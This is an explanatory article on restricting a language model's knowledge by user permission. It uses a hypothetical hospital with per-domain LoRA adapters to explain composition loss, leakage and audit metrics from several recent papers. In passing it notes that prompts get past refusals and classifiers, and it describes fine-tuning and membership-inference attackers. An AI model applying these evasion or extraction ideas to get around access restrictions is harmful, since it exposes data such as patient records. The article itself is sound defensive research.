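# Restricting a language model's knowledge by domain: the cost to authorised questions that span domains, and what unauthorised users can still infer

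## What is restricted, for whom, and how the two costs are measured

As a large language model learns to predict text, it stores much of that text's content in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this stored content parametric knowledge to distinguish it from text in the prompt, which the model can use for its current answer but which doesn't change the weights.

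Developers usually serve the same weights to every user, so a model trained on virology papers or a payroll file has that knowledge available in every conversation, whoever is asking. Some developers and organisations want to vary what the model knows by user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment that includes advanced virology for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and leaves it out everywhere else, with the same general performance in both cases. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own files (continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of texts) has a similar problem when its finance staff are allowed to see salaries but its sales staff are not.

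Restricting a model's knowledge by domain has two possible costs. A user with permission for several domains may get worse answers to questions that span them, and a user without permission for a domain may still obtain its content.

Restricting what each user can get from a language model applies least privilege, one of eight design principles for secure computers that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user operates with only the permissions the job requires. Their example was the military rule of "need-to-know". The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and it also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, argue that deployed language models almost never follow it, since everyone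 reaches the same weights through the same endpoint. Filters on the output leave the knowledge in place, and a separate model for each user costs too much. Least privilege also requires that users have enough permissions to do the job, so damage to legitimate answers counts against a restriction just as leaks do.

### Domains, profiles and adapters

A domain is a body of knowledge or data that one permission covers. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, define it for company data as a collection of records that require identical credentials. A profile is the set of domains that a given user may draw on. In their scheme a surrounding system checks the user's credentials, looks up the profile and attaches it to each query, and the user can neither see nor edit it. (Saltzer and Schroeder used "domain" for everything a user can currently access, which is closer to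 a profile.)

The example throughout is an imaginary hospital that trains one model on three domains: pharmacology, patient records and billing. A ward pharmacist can access pharmacology and patient records. A billing clerk can access billing, and also pharmacology because invoices list drugs, but not patient records.

Some domains have clearer boundaries than others. Patient records are particular facts in particular files, which already have access lists. Pharmacology is a subject that overlaps with chemistry and general medicine, with no clear border between them. Roland and colleagues concede that when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

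A hospital could keep patient records in a database instead of in the model's weights, and have a search program paste the relevant record into the prompt. As Jayaraman and colleagues note, the search program then has to enforce the permissions, and the problem is closer to ordinary file security. In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) argue that retrieval requires a model that already understands the domain it is searching. In their case, the model turns plain English into database queries, so it needs to know the layout of the database, which may itself be secret.

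A common way to store a domain separately is in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on that domain and attached to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. The adapter is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W in the base model, so that the layer multiplies its input by W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, meaning that B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

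### Where a restriction can sit

- **In the training data.** The developer leaves a domain's texts out, which goes by the name of data filtering, and the weights never absorb them.
- **In separable weights.** The developer confines a domain to an adapter, or to a module (a block of weights inside the model that pretraining reserves for that domain), and switches it off for users without the permission.
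- **In gated weights.** All domains share the same weights, and for each profile the system disables the part of the computation on which the restricted domain most depends.
- **In checks on requests and answers.** Trained refusals, classifiers and the account tiers of commercial services block the exchange while the knowledge stays in the weights.

Unlearning, which edits a trained model's weights to remove knowledge, fits this list awkwardly. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) point out in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that the result is again a single model that every user receives. A hospital that used unlearning to make separate versions for pharmacists and clerks would have to keep two edited models.

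Checks are the easiest of these to change, and companies already use them widely, but users can get past them with carefully worded prompts. Roland and colleagues say that developers have to retune refusals and classifiers for every release. They also say that tiers apply to whole accounts and whole models, so a user gets either every capability or a model that is weaker in every domain.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

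- The pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain. She holds two domains, but pharmacology alone answers this. It is a **single-domain question from a user who holds several domains**.
- The pharmacist asks whether the patient in bed 12 is on too much gabapentin. Pharmacology supplies the fact that the kidneys clear the drug, patient records supply the kidney results, and neither is enough without the other. This is a **joint question**: one that a model can answer only with knowledge from two or more domains.
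- The clerk asks what condition the patient in bed 12 has. The answer is in patient records, which he does not hold. It is a **restricted question**.

A good score on single-domain questions is weak evidence that a model can answer questions that span domains, and the literature treats this distinction a little carelessly. Jayaraman and colleagues test users who hold two or more domains, but every test question still belongs to one domain. The result shows whether the domains interfere with each other, but doesn't test whether the model can combine them. Roland and colleagues also leave this untested, because they switch on all their modules at once and then measure how well the model predicts text from each domain separately.

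Alabdulkareem and colleagues built joint questions. One is a request for store managers in Texas together with teachers of certain subjects, and the correct query has to link tables from two otherwise unrelated databases.

### What authorised users lose

To price a restriction for the pharmacist, give the same joint questions to three models. The full model trained on all three of the hospital's domains. The profile model trained on pharmacology and patient records together, and on nothing from billing. The served model is whatever she actually gets, for instance a base model with two adapters that the hospital trained separately. Suppose they score 80%, 74% and 55%. (These figures are invented, as are those for the clerk below.) The total cost is 25 points, and it splits:

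80 − 55 = (80 − 74) + (74 − 55) = 6 + 19

The 6 points are collateral loss, the accuracy lost on permitted knowledge because a restricted domain was removed. Billing texts also mention drugs and diagnoses, so a model trained without them has had less practice with both. The 19 points are composition loss, the accuracy lost on joint questions when separately trained parts are combined, compared with a model trained on the same domains together. We separate the two losses because their remedies differ. Better adapters are unlikely to recover the 6 points, which come from the hospital's decision about who may see what, while the other 19 come from how the parts are trained and combined.

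Collateral loss can be sizeable even when no question spans domains. Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, once with a single adapter for all domains and once with an adapter per domain. On held-out questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, accuracy was 60% with the shared adapter and 49% with the separate ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten subject areas, it fell from 17% to 2%, and on Reuters news it hardly changed (17% and 18%). A user with access to one domain has nothing to compose, so the whole gap counts as collateral loss. They attribute the SimpleQA drop to training each of the ten adapters on only a fraction of a small dataset, which suggests that the loss there has less to do with related knowledge than with the amount of training. They also ran each setting only once, and the weapons scores varied a lot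 between domains, so the 11-point gap is a rough figure.

Vanagas and colleagues define collateral differently, as the accuracy of the unrestricted model minus that of the restricted one, both from the same weights. If the unrestricted setting also scored 80% on the pharmacist's questions, collateral under that definition would be a single figure of 25 points. The definition is reasonable when there is only one set of weights to measure, but their collateral is a different quantity from the 6 points above.

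The phrase "trained together" is a more serious source of error, because it can describe two reference models that give very different composition losses. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained two such models on the same three databases. One was also trained on example questions that span databases, and it scored 98% to 100% on new joint questions of the same machine-generated type. The other, whose training included no spanning examples, scored between 0% and 2%. If a served model gets 1% of joint questions right, its composition loss is about 98 points against the first reference and roughly zero against the second.

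A composition loss is hard to interpret unless we know which reference it uses. For the hospital, the fairer reference probably includes texts that span domains, because such texts exist. For example, the pharmacist is allowed to read a discharge letter that gives both the kidney results and the reduced dose. But when each adapter trains on one domain, that letter doesn't clearly belong in any adapter's training data.

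Composition loss can be negative, meaning that the served model beats the profile model. Roland and colleagues train their modules in a single run over all domains, and they suspect that this helps the permitted modules because learning from one domain transfers to another. In their method the restricted texts also update some of the weights that all users share, so such a gain is a reason to check more carefully for leakage.

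### What unauthorised users still get

Leakage is the accuracy above chance that a user gets on questions about a domain outside the profile. Let the clerk put restricted questions to the model in multiple-choice form, with four possible conditions for each patient. Blind guessing scores 25%. A model that never saw the patient records, which is simply the profile model for the clerk, scores 34%. The model that the hospital serves him scores 40%. Then:

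40 − 25 = (40 − 34) + (34 − 25) = 6 + 9

The 6 points come from a failure of the mechanism, which lets through something from the patient records that it should block. The 9 points would remain even if the mechanism were perfect. Some of them come from general skill, such as ruling out an implausible option or guessing a common disease. The rest come from inference, where the clerk or the model works out restricted content from content the clerk is allowed to have. For example, if an invoice shows that a patient gets lithium every month, anyone who knows from pharmacology that lithium treats bipolar disorder can infer the diagnosis without opening a record. Database designers had met this problem by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned it and set it aside.

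Separating inference from general skill requires another model, trained without pharmacology as well. If removing pharmacology lowers the score from 34% towards chance, the earlier model was using pharmacology to infer the answers.

Working out a diagnosis from an invoice and a drug reference, as in the pharmacist example, is the same operation as answering a joint question. An engineer who reduces composition loss by making the model better at combining domains may well also make it better at inferring restricted information.

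Researchers disagree about the baseline for leakage, mostly without saying so. Vanagas and colleagues count a domain as separated when accuracy on it is no higher than chance plus a small tolerance. The clerk's never-trained model would fail that test at any tolerance below 9 points, although it has no restricted knowledge to leak. Vanagas and colleagues sensibly give no extra credit for scores below chance when they search for settings, because a model has to identify the right answer and avoid it to do worse than guessing.

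Roland and colleagues instead compare the restricted model with one that was never trained on the restricted topic. They score each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of a reference model's training needed to reach the same loss (the error in predicting text). A ratio of 1.0 matches the reference, and lower is worse. In an experiment on children's stories, a small model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, while the modular model with that topic switched off scored 0.61. By this measure the mechanism leaked nothing, though the modular model was also slightly worse on ordinary stories (0.94 against 0.96), which may account for some of the difference. Much of any model's early progress is in learning general language, and a story about a deadline is mostly ordinary English, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that the model had learned 65% of what there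 is to know about deadlines.

Every leakage figure also depends on how hard the tester tried. Vanagas and colleagues assume a user who can send queries and read the answers but cannot access the weights. Roland and colleagues also test an attacker who fine-tunes the model on about half a million tokens (word fragments) of restricted text. The clerk at his terminal is the first kind of user. The fine-tuning attacker matters if the weights are public or stolen.

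### Why not train one model per profile?

Both calculations use the profile model as the standard of comparison, so the obvious suggestion is to serve that model to users. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models a gold standard for access control. Such a model was not trained on the restricted texts, so it has no knowledge of them to restore, whereas a few examples can be enough to restore what unlearning seemed to remove. It was also trained on its user's domains together, so its composition loss is zero by definition. However, it does not eliminate inference, as the clerk's 9 points show. It also depends on correct sorting, because a patient letter misfiled under billing would train the clerk's model on information about the patient.

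Filtering needs a separately trained model for each profile, and n domains allow up to 2ⁿ profiles because each domain is either in a profile or out of it. (The lattice, or ordered set, in Vanagas and colleagues' method is different and far larger. Its members are settings of the controls inside a single model, not sets of domains.) The hospital's three domains give 8 profiles, counting the empty one. Ten domains give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. Roland and colleagues have four restricted domains, on top of general knowledge that every user has, so filtering would need 16 training runs to cover their profiles. A change in the billing data would also mean retraining 512 models with ten domains, since half of all possible profiles contain billing.

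Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations than the maximum, and they are surely right. A hospital with ten domains might have thirty job roles. But thirty full training runs are still too many for a large model, and in the experiments of Roland and colleagues, filtering for just five profiles took five times as much training as a single model. Training an adapter for each combination takes less computation than training a whole model, but the number of combinations stays the same. With one adapter per domain, the number of adapters grows linearly with the number of domains, so ten adapters cover all 1,024 profiles, provided that they still work when a user needs several at once.

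## One adapter per domain, and what happens when several are switched on

### Training the adapters and choosing among them

The hospital attaches three untrained LoRA adapters to a frozen base model, one each for pharmacology, patient records and billing, and keeps a table of which adapter belongs to which domain. Each small training batch comes from a single domain. For a batch of invoices, the training program looks up the billing adapter in the table, switches the other two off and adjusts only the billing adapter's A and B matrices.

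When the clerk asks a question, the system looks up his profile in the same table and loads the adapters for billing and pharmacology before the model processes the question. Jayaraman and colleagues followed this procedure with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One training pass through a dataset took between a few minutes and a couple of hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Earlier papers also trained separate modules for each domain. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, gave each domain an "expert", a small trainable block in every layer of an otherwise frozen model. *AdapterSwap* (2024) used LoRA adapters and split large domains into several shards, each with its own adapter. Separate adapters also make deletion easier. If a patient withdraws her records, the hospital retrains only the adapter trained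 on them.

### Why an adapter that is not loaded cannot leak

With the clerk's two adapters loaded and averaged, a layer with input x computes:

Wx + ½(B₁A₁x + B₃A₃x)

Here the subscript 1 stands for pharmacology and 3 for billing. The matrices for patient records, B₂ and A₂, don't appear. W stayed frozen while the adapters were trained, and the other two adapters were trained only on their own domains, so none of the loaded weights depend on the patient records. Even a clever prompt therefore can't recover the records, as it might from a model that had been trained on them and merely refused to reveal them.

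Jayaraman and colleagues call a response *relevant* to a user's domains if the model produced it using only parameters trained on those domains and parameters that belong to no domain. By their definition, a system enforces access control correctly if its response to every query is relevant to the user's domains. Their proof is short because the table guarantees this condition by construction. It assumes that the system identifies each user's domains correctly and that users can't tamper with the result.

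"Relevant" is an odd word for such a response, which can be wrong or off topic. It can also contain a restricted fact. For example, the base model may have learned about a patient from a news story during pretraining, or an invoice for lithium may reveal a patient's diagnosis. Both cases satisfy the definition because it concerns which weights were used, not what the answer reveals.

Tiwari and colleagues use a stricter condition from computer security called non-interference. A model meets it if a user's output probabilities stay the same when the model is retrained on data that differs only in domains the user may not access. For example, if the hospital swapped its patient records for another hospital's and retrained the model, the model should give the clerk exactly the same output probabilities. The condition still permits the lithium inference, which needs no patient records.

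Non-interference also covers the choice of adapters. Suppose a user has access to forty domains and the system loads only the few adapters that suit the question. A selector trained on all the domains could reveal something about a restricted one through its choices. Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare each query with the permitted domains only. The selector in *AdapterSwap* is a statistical model fitted on samples from every partition, so the adapters it selects for a clerk could in principle depend on patient records. Any such leak is probably tiny, but the guarantee of non-interference is no longer exact.

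Later work tries to avoid the problem. *SEQR* (2025) selects the adapter that responds most strongly to the input, so it needs no trained selector and no data sharing between partitions. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) stores one typical response direction for each adapter in each layer, and acknowledges that these directions may preserve information about the underlying data.

### Auditing the separation from outside

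A proof about the design doesn't rule out a bug in the program, such as a table that sends two domains to one adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore describe an audit that needs nothing but ordinary queries:

1. The auditor logs in as a user with one set of domains, say patient records alone, and asks what condition the patient in bed 12 has.
2. The system checks the credentials and returns an answer.
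3. The auditor logs in as a user whose domains don't overlap with that set, such as the billing clerk, and sends the same question.
4. The system checks the new credentials and answers again.
5. The auditor scores both answers for what they convey about patient records, and passes the system if the scores differ by at least a threshold α.

This expected difference is called the access advantage. The two sets of domains must not overlap, because shared domains shrink the difference. This makes it awkward to audit a real organisation. The pharmacist and the clerk both have access to pharmacology, so the auditor can't compare them directly and has to make up users who share no domains.

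The audit needs a way to score answers, and they propose two. The Utility Gap Index (UGI) uses the quality of the answers:

UGI = average over all pairs (Sᵢ, Sⱼ) of |U(Sᵢ) − U(Sⱼ)|

Sᵢ and Sⱼ are two non-overlapping sets of domains. U(Sᵢ) is the quality of the answers to questions about Sᵢ when the adapters for Sᵢ are loaded, and U(Sⱼ) is the quality of the answers to the same questions when the adapters for Sⱼ are loaded instead. Quality can mean exact-match accuracy or similarity to the correct answer. For accuracy, the paper considers a gap above 0.2 between U(Sᵢ) and U(Sⱼ) sufficient to conclude that access control is working.

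The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference, a family of attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest attack relies on loss, because a model usually predicts a text with less error if it trained on that text. The auditor loads the adapters for Sᵢ, collects training texts from both Sᵢ and Sⱼ, and measures how well the attack separates them:

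DDI(m) = average over all pairs (Sᵢ, Sⱼ) of m(O(Sᵢ, Sⱼ))

O is the attack's output, and m measures the attack's success. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a random text from Sᵢ gets a higher membership score than a random text from Sⱼ. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

When each user had access to one domain, the DDI on Llama was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the five datasets, and the accuracy gap on SimpleQA was about 0.50. As a baseline, Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on all domains together and put an instruction such as "use domain 1" in front of each query. For this baseline, the accuracy gap was nearly zero and the DDI was about 0.5. They think the instruction had so little effect because it differed between domains by only a token or two.

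Neither index measures leakage, because neither uses a model that never trained on the restricted domain as its reference. Suppose the user with access to patient records scores 70% on questions about them and the clerk scores 45%. The 25-point gap passes the audit, but if a model that never trained on the records scores 34%, the clerk's score is 11 points higher than it should be. The DDI can also miss leakage, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every text from Sᵢ has a lower loss than every text from Sⱼ, the DDI is a perfect 1.0, even if the model has also partly learned the Sⱼ texts.

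Researchers disagree on whether a high or low DDI is better. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) reuses the index and treats a value of about 0.65 as a sign that adapters give no strong privacy guarantee, because it is above chance. Jayaraman and colleagues would consider 0.65 disappointingly low. A high DDI lets an auditor confirm which adapter is loaded, but it also lets anyone who can run the attack tell which documents that adapter was trained on. This matters less if the person is allowed to read those documents anyway.

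### Three ways to serve a user with several domains

The pharmacist needs pharmacology and patient records at the same time. Jayaraman and colleagues compare three ways to provide them.

- **Activate** loads both adapters and averages their activations (the numbers they output inside the model). Each adapter then works at half strength, and with five domains it would work at a fifth.
- **Merge** combines the adapters' matrices into a single adapter in advance. They tried several published methods and chose one based on singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main directions.
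- **Union** sets the separate adapters aside and trains a new one on the pooled data of both domains.

Union is the profile model in adapter form, so its lead over Activate and Merge is a rough estimate of what separate training costs.

They tested all three on five datasets, with each user holding two domains. Besides SimpleQA, these were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), WMDP (multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons), RCV1 (Reuters news) and PubMedQA (biomedical articles). These are the utility gaps in exact-match accuracy, which they did not report for PubMedQA:

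| Dataset | Llama: Activate | Llama: Merge | Llama: Union | Mistral: Activate | Mistral: Merge | Mistral: Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Union performs best in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. The differences between Activate and Merge are mostly small compared with the spread across domains (about 0.07 on SimpleQA with Llama). The two methods may also work similarly. If Activate averages the adapters' outputs inside each layer, that is mathematically the same as averaging their weight updates, because matrix multiplication is linear. Merge would then differ only in combining the updates in a more elaborate way than a plain average.

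Jayaraman and colleagues report "catastrophic performance degradation" under Activate beyond two domains. Merge overtakes Activate but also gets steadily worse as they add domains, while Union keeps its gap beyond four domains. So ten adapters can't cover all 1,024 profiles when combined with Activate or Merge.

Union avoids that problem but requires more training. Ten domains form 45 possible pairs, and training one adapter per pair means using each domain's data nine times. With an adapter for every possible combination, each domain's data would be used 512 times, and deleting one patient's file would mean retraining 512 adapters, as with one model per profile. Like Union, Merge requires the combinations to be known in advance, but it can build each one from existing adapters without further training.

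### What the utility gap measures

According to the proof, all three methods keep domains apart equally well. The differences in the table are in the quality of their answers.

Suppose the user with access to patient records gets correct answers to 70% of questions about them and the clerk gets 10%, a gap of 60 points. The gap falls to 20 if a second adapter interferes and cuts the user's score to 30% while the clerk's stays at 10%. It also falls to 20 if the records leak and the clerk's score rises to 50%, so the index can't distinguish a damaged model from a leaky one.

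Activate and Merge would both fail the 0.2 threshold on SimpleQA with Llama, despite perfect separation. Jayaraman and colleagues recognise that interference reduces the gap and recommend the DDI as the better check on enforcement. With the loss-based attack, the DDI is nearly the same for all three methods on the same questions (0.96, 0.95 and 0.97).

The gap is more useful as a measure of quality, but it mostly reflects memorised answers. The single-domain Llama adapters that scored only 2% on held-out SimpleQA questions gave the exact answer to 55% of those they had trained on. A gap between two accuracies can't be larger than the higher accuracy, so a gap of 0.59 is very hard to explain unless the test used training questions, although the paper doesn't state this outright. In that case, the table shows how much memorised material the model can still recall when a user has access to a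 second domain. That is close to what the hospital needs for patient records, but not for pharmacology, because the pharmacist will mostly ask questions that nobody wrote down in advance.

PubMedQA shows almost no gap under any method, between 0.00 and 0.01 on measures of text similarity. Jayaraman and colleagues created its ten domains artificially by dividing a single collection with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, so the domains have the same underlying distribution. An adapter for one domain does about as well on another domain's questions as that domain's own adapter.

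Two other factors probably contribute. Each question comes with a passage of context, so a model relies less on stored knowledge. The adapters had also memorised very little, so loading the wrong one loses hardly anything. Their score for overlap with the correct wording was 0.10 on training questions and 0.09 on new ones.

The DDI on PubMedQA is 1.00 for the strongest attack with one domain per user. An auditor can identify the loaded adapter almost perfectly, so access control is working as designed. But it withholds almost nothing of practical value here, because users without permission get answers about as good as those of users with it.

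None of these test questions spans domains, so Union's lead shows only that adding a second domain need not harm performance on the first. An adapter trained on pooled data may still fail at questions that span domains, as Alabdulkareem and colleagues' model did when it was trained without examples of them.

### Why adapters interfere

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues found that the angle between two adapters poorly predicted how well they worked in combination. They were testing a geometric explanation, in which each adapter shifts the model's weights in some direction and combining two adapters with overlapping directions garbles both. If so, keeping the directions at right angles should help. Using the same two base models, they merged adapters with an ordinary average and with a method that averages directions and magnitudes separately. Both methods scored 0.0053 on pairs of SimpleQA domains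 with Llama. The researchers suggest that the interference arises later, in the nonlinear parts of the network that all adapters share.

Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. An accuracy of 0.0053 is about one right answer in 190, and on Mistral it was about one in 80. When both methods score that close to zero, a better merge would be unlikely to show much advantage.

Part of the answer may simply be dilution. Under averaging, the pharmacist's adapter for patient records runs at half the strength it had in training, alongside a half-strength adapter that wasn't trained on patient records. Adding the updates at full strength causes the opposite problem. *Locket* (2025) describes a commercial scheme in which each adapter makes the model refuse one paid feature, and a client's model includes the adapters for every feature the client hasn't bought. The combined adapters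 strengthened refusal so much that the model also refused features the client had paid for. The fix was to cap the merged update in each layer at the size of the largest single-adapter update in that layer.

Merging methods are still changing, so the Merge results may not hold for newer ones. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (Panariello, Marczak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method designed to avoid the computation needed to merge full-sized matrices.

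### Combining predictions instead of weights

A system can also run the whole model separately with each adapter and combine only the final predictions. Tiwari and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using 50 Reddit forums as the domains. For each input, the system selects at most three permitted adapters and averages their predictions for the next token. It uses Bayes' rule to weight each adapter in proportion to the probability it assigned to the text so far, so adapters that have predicted well count for more.

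They measured perplexity, a form of prediction error in which lower is better, across 500 randomly chosen profiles. With one permitted forum, perplexity was on average 11.5% lower than for the base model. With all 50 permitted, it was 38% lower, compared with 48% lower for a single model fine-tuned on all the forums together. So even with every permission, perplexity was about a fifth higher than under joint training (0.62 of the base model's against 0.52). The pattern was similar for code, with 79 repositories as domains. Perplexity fell by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, against roughly 75% for joint training.

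This composition loss, measured on text from one domain at a time, is real but far milder than the collapse under Activate. When Tiwari and colleagues merged the experts' weights instead of their predictions, the best reduction on the forums fell from 38% to 29%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since a slight error in a prediction barely affects perplexity but can ruin an exact answer. Still, mixing the experts' predictions seems to do less damage than mixing inside the network. It requires one full run of the model per expert. With three chips running in parallel, this added at most 1.9% to the response time but used about three times the computation.

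Their most interesting result is for users who lacked access to the forum a text came from but had access to many others. The best reduction in perplexity for these users was only about 8% smaller than with that forum included, so the other experts nearly made up for the missing one. This helps users who ask about an unfamiliar subject, but it makes the restriction less effective. As with the children's stories about deadlines, though, much of the improvement may come from ordinary language and not from restricted facts.

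*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) applies similar selection to LoRA adapters in a company chatbot. The system stores each adapter with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about) of its training documents. For each query, it retrieves the adapters that the user may access and whose documents resemble the query. If it retrieves more than one, it merges their responses, weighted by similarity score. The system doesn't require training a selector. Lazier and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds leading methods for mixing LoRA adapters on two datasets.

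Selection by similarity should reduce interference, because the pharmacist's query no longer activates unrelated domains. But a joint question such as "Is the patient in bed 12 on too much gabapentin?" may look much more like a patient record than a pharmacology text. The system could then give pharmacology a small weight or leave it out, even though the pharmacist has permission to use it and the answer depends on it.

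Even with both adapters selected, a weighted average of their predictions doesn't combine their knowledge in the way the question requires. The patient-records adapter supplies the kidney results and the pharmacology adapter supplies the dosing rule, but neither contains enough information to favour "yes" or "no", so averaging their predictions only gives another guess. Averaging could work if the model first writes the kidney results into its answer, because the pharmacology adapter can then use them as text. It would therefore work better with long answers that include the intermediate steps, and with weights that change as the answer proceeds, as they do under Bayes' rule.

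Averaging can also suppress whatever only one model has learned. A separate model for each access level may have too little training data to be useful, so *DOMBA*, by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, combines two models trained on documents with different access levels. It uses an average that stays close to the lower of their two probabilities. If one model gives a patient's surname a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is about 0.2, but the harmonic mean, which can never exceed twice the smaller number, is about 0.0002.

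General medical language passes through because both models have learned it, but the surname does not. This kind of combination is wrong for the pharmacist, because only one of the models would have the patient's kidney results.

### One adapter per request

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a system that never combines adapters, because it loads exactly one for each request. The system is called LOCKET and is unrelated to the paid-feature scheme of nearly the same name. The user's key is a special token at the start of the prompt. A small network uses the model's internal state at that token to pick an adapter, then removes the key before the model answers. If the key is missing or invalid, the system uses an adapter trained on sanitised data.

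The model processes text from left to right, so its state at the key can't depend on later text, and nothing written after the key can change which adapter is loaded. This makes the key much stronger than an instruction such as "use domain 1", although a stolen key works until the organisation revokes it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy report that the network selected the right adapter every time in their tests and that the extra step added less than 4% to the response time.

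Each of their adapters corresponds to a privacy policy rather than a subject. For example, one is trained on a company's raw emails and another on the same emails with names and addresses masked. A user with a valid key gets an adapter trained on the whole raw dataset, so no adapters have to be combined and there is no composition loss.

The same routing would work poorly for the hospital's three domains. The question about bed 12 needs both the dosing rule and the kidney results, but the system would have to choose between the adapter that has one and the adapter that has the other. The hospital could train another adapter on both domains, but that is the Union approach, which requires training a separate adapter for every combination.

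The adapter for patient records may be enough for the pharmacist's question here, because gabapentin is a common drug and the base model probably learned from public texts that the kidneys clear it. Single-adapter routing fails when a question needs private information from two domains, for instance when she has to apply the hospital's own dosing protocol for a trial drug to one of its patients.

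## Questions that need two domains at once

To apply the trial-drug protocol to her patient, the pharmacist needs an answer that draws on two adapters at once. *SecureLLM*, which Alabdulkareem and colleagues built at MIT in 2024, is an early test of this situation. Its base model, Llama-2-7B, is long superseded, so its scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities, but the design is still worth studying in detail.

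### Three databases and a question that links two of them

The domains are three automatically generated databases, each with two or three tables. One covers shops and their stock, and another covers a school's teachers and classes. The subjects are unrelated, but some columns, such as people's names, appear in more than one database, so a query can link the databases.

The model answers each English question by writing only the conditions that select the rows, in SQL, the standard database language. A program then builds the full query and runs it.

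Alabdulkareem and colleagues wrote a grammar that produces English questions paired with their correct queries, and used it to generate 100,000 pairs for each database and each combination of databases. They then trained one LoRA adapter per database on that database's pairs alone, so no adapter's training data included a query that links two databases.

In full, the joint question about managers in Texas also asks for the teachers under 86 whose English, sociology or art classes got grades above 89. The correct query works like this:

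1. Link `classes` to `instructors` by the teacher's ID number. Both tables are in the school database.
2. Link `instructors` to `store` wherever the same name appears in both. This step crosses from one database to the other.
3. Keep the rows where `store.location` is Texas.
4. Of those, keep the rows where the teacher's age, the subject and the grade all fit.
5. Return `store.name`.

The query returns only people who are both a manager and a teacher, although most readers of the English question would expect two lists. A model could learn this convention only from examples that span databases. Some of the benefit of training on combinations may therefore come from learning the grammar's conventions.

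The database also combines most of the information here. The model has to name the right columns from both databases in one answer, but it doesn't have to use a teacher's age to work out a shop's location. The pharmacist's question is harder in this respect, because the kidney results change what the dosing rule implies. Alabdulkareem and colleagues acknowledge that their methods suit an idealised case in which each piece of the output depends on one domain at a time, and that reasoning across domains departs from this case.

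### Rules for combining the adapters

They tried several published ways of combining adapters. LoraHub adds the adapters' A matrices together and their B matrices together before multiplying. For two adapters, a layer then computes:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)x = B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + B₁A₂x + B₂A₁x

The last two terms multiply matrices from different adapters that were not trained together, so they probably add mostly noise. The full LoraHub method also learns a weight for each adapter. Alabdulkareem and colleagues left that stage out because it would need separate tuning for every combination of domains, so their results are for a reduced version of LoraHub.

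PEM Addition runs each adapter separately inside the layer and adds the outputs, which leaves only the first two terms. In informal tests, averaging the outputs was about half as effective as adding them. Concatenation, which joins the adapters into one larger adapter, performed significantly worse than PEM Addition. This is odd because the usual form of concatenation also gives exactly B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from implementation details such as scaling.

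They then proposed two rules of their own. One of them, Maximum Difference, compares the adapters' outputs number by number inside each layer and keeps whichever number is further from zero.

Logit composition, which worked best, runs the whole model once with each adapter, as Tiwari and colleagues did, and combines only the outputs. Each run gives every possible next token a logit, the raw score that a model normally converts into a probability. The system keeps each token's highest logit across the runs and chooses the next token from these scores.

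Suppose the query so far ends in "store." and the next word should be "location". To use invented numbers, the shop adapter gives "location" a logit of 15. The school adapter, which never trained on the store table, gives it 4 and gives no other token more than 7. The combined score for "location" is 15, so it becomes the next word. A few words later, the query needs a column from the school database, and the school adapter gives the higher scores. Both runs process everything written so far, so each can continue from text that the other produced.

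With the maximum, a single adapter is enough to put a word into the answer, which suits a user who has permission for every adapter in the mix. The average in *DOMBA* has the opposite effect, suppressing whatever only one model has learned.

Logit composition depends on each adapter giving low scores outside its own domain. The likely weak point is the switch between domains. Once the query contains all the conditions on the shop, the shop adapter may give a high score to ending it, because its training queries always ended without mentioning a teacher. Neither adapter's training data included a query that moves on to another database.

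Taking the maximum also can't settle contradictions, because it would favour whichever adapter gives the higher score, whether or not that adapter is right. Alabdulkareem and colleagues mention organisations in which one store of information deliberately contradicts another to protect a secret. They suggest giving more weight to the more confidential source, but didn't test this.

### Results on the joint questions

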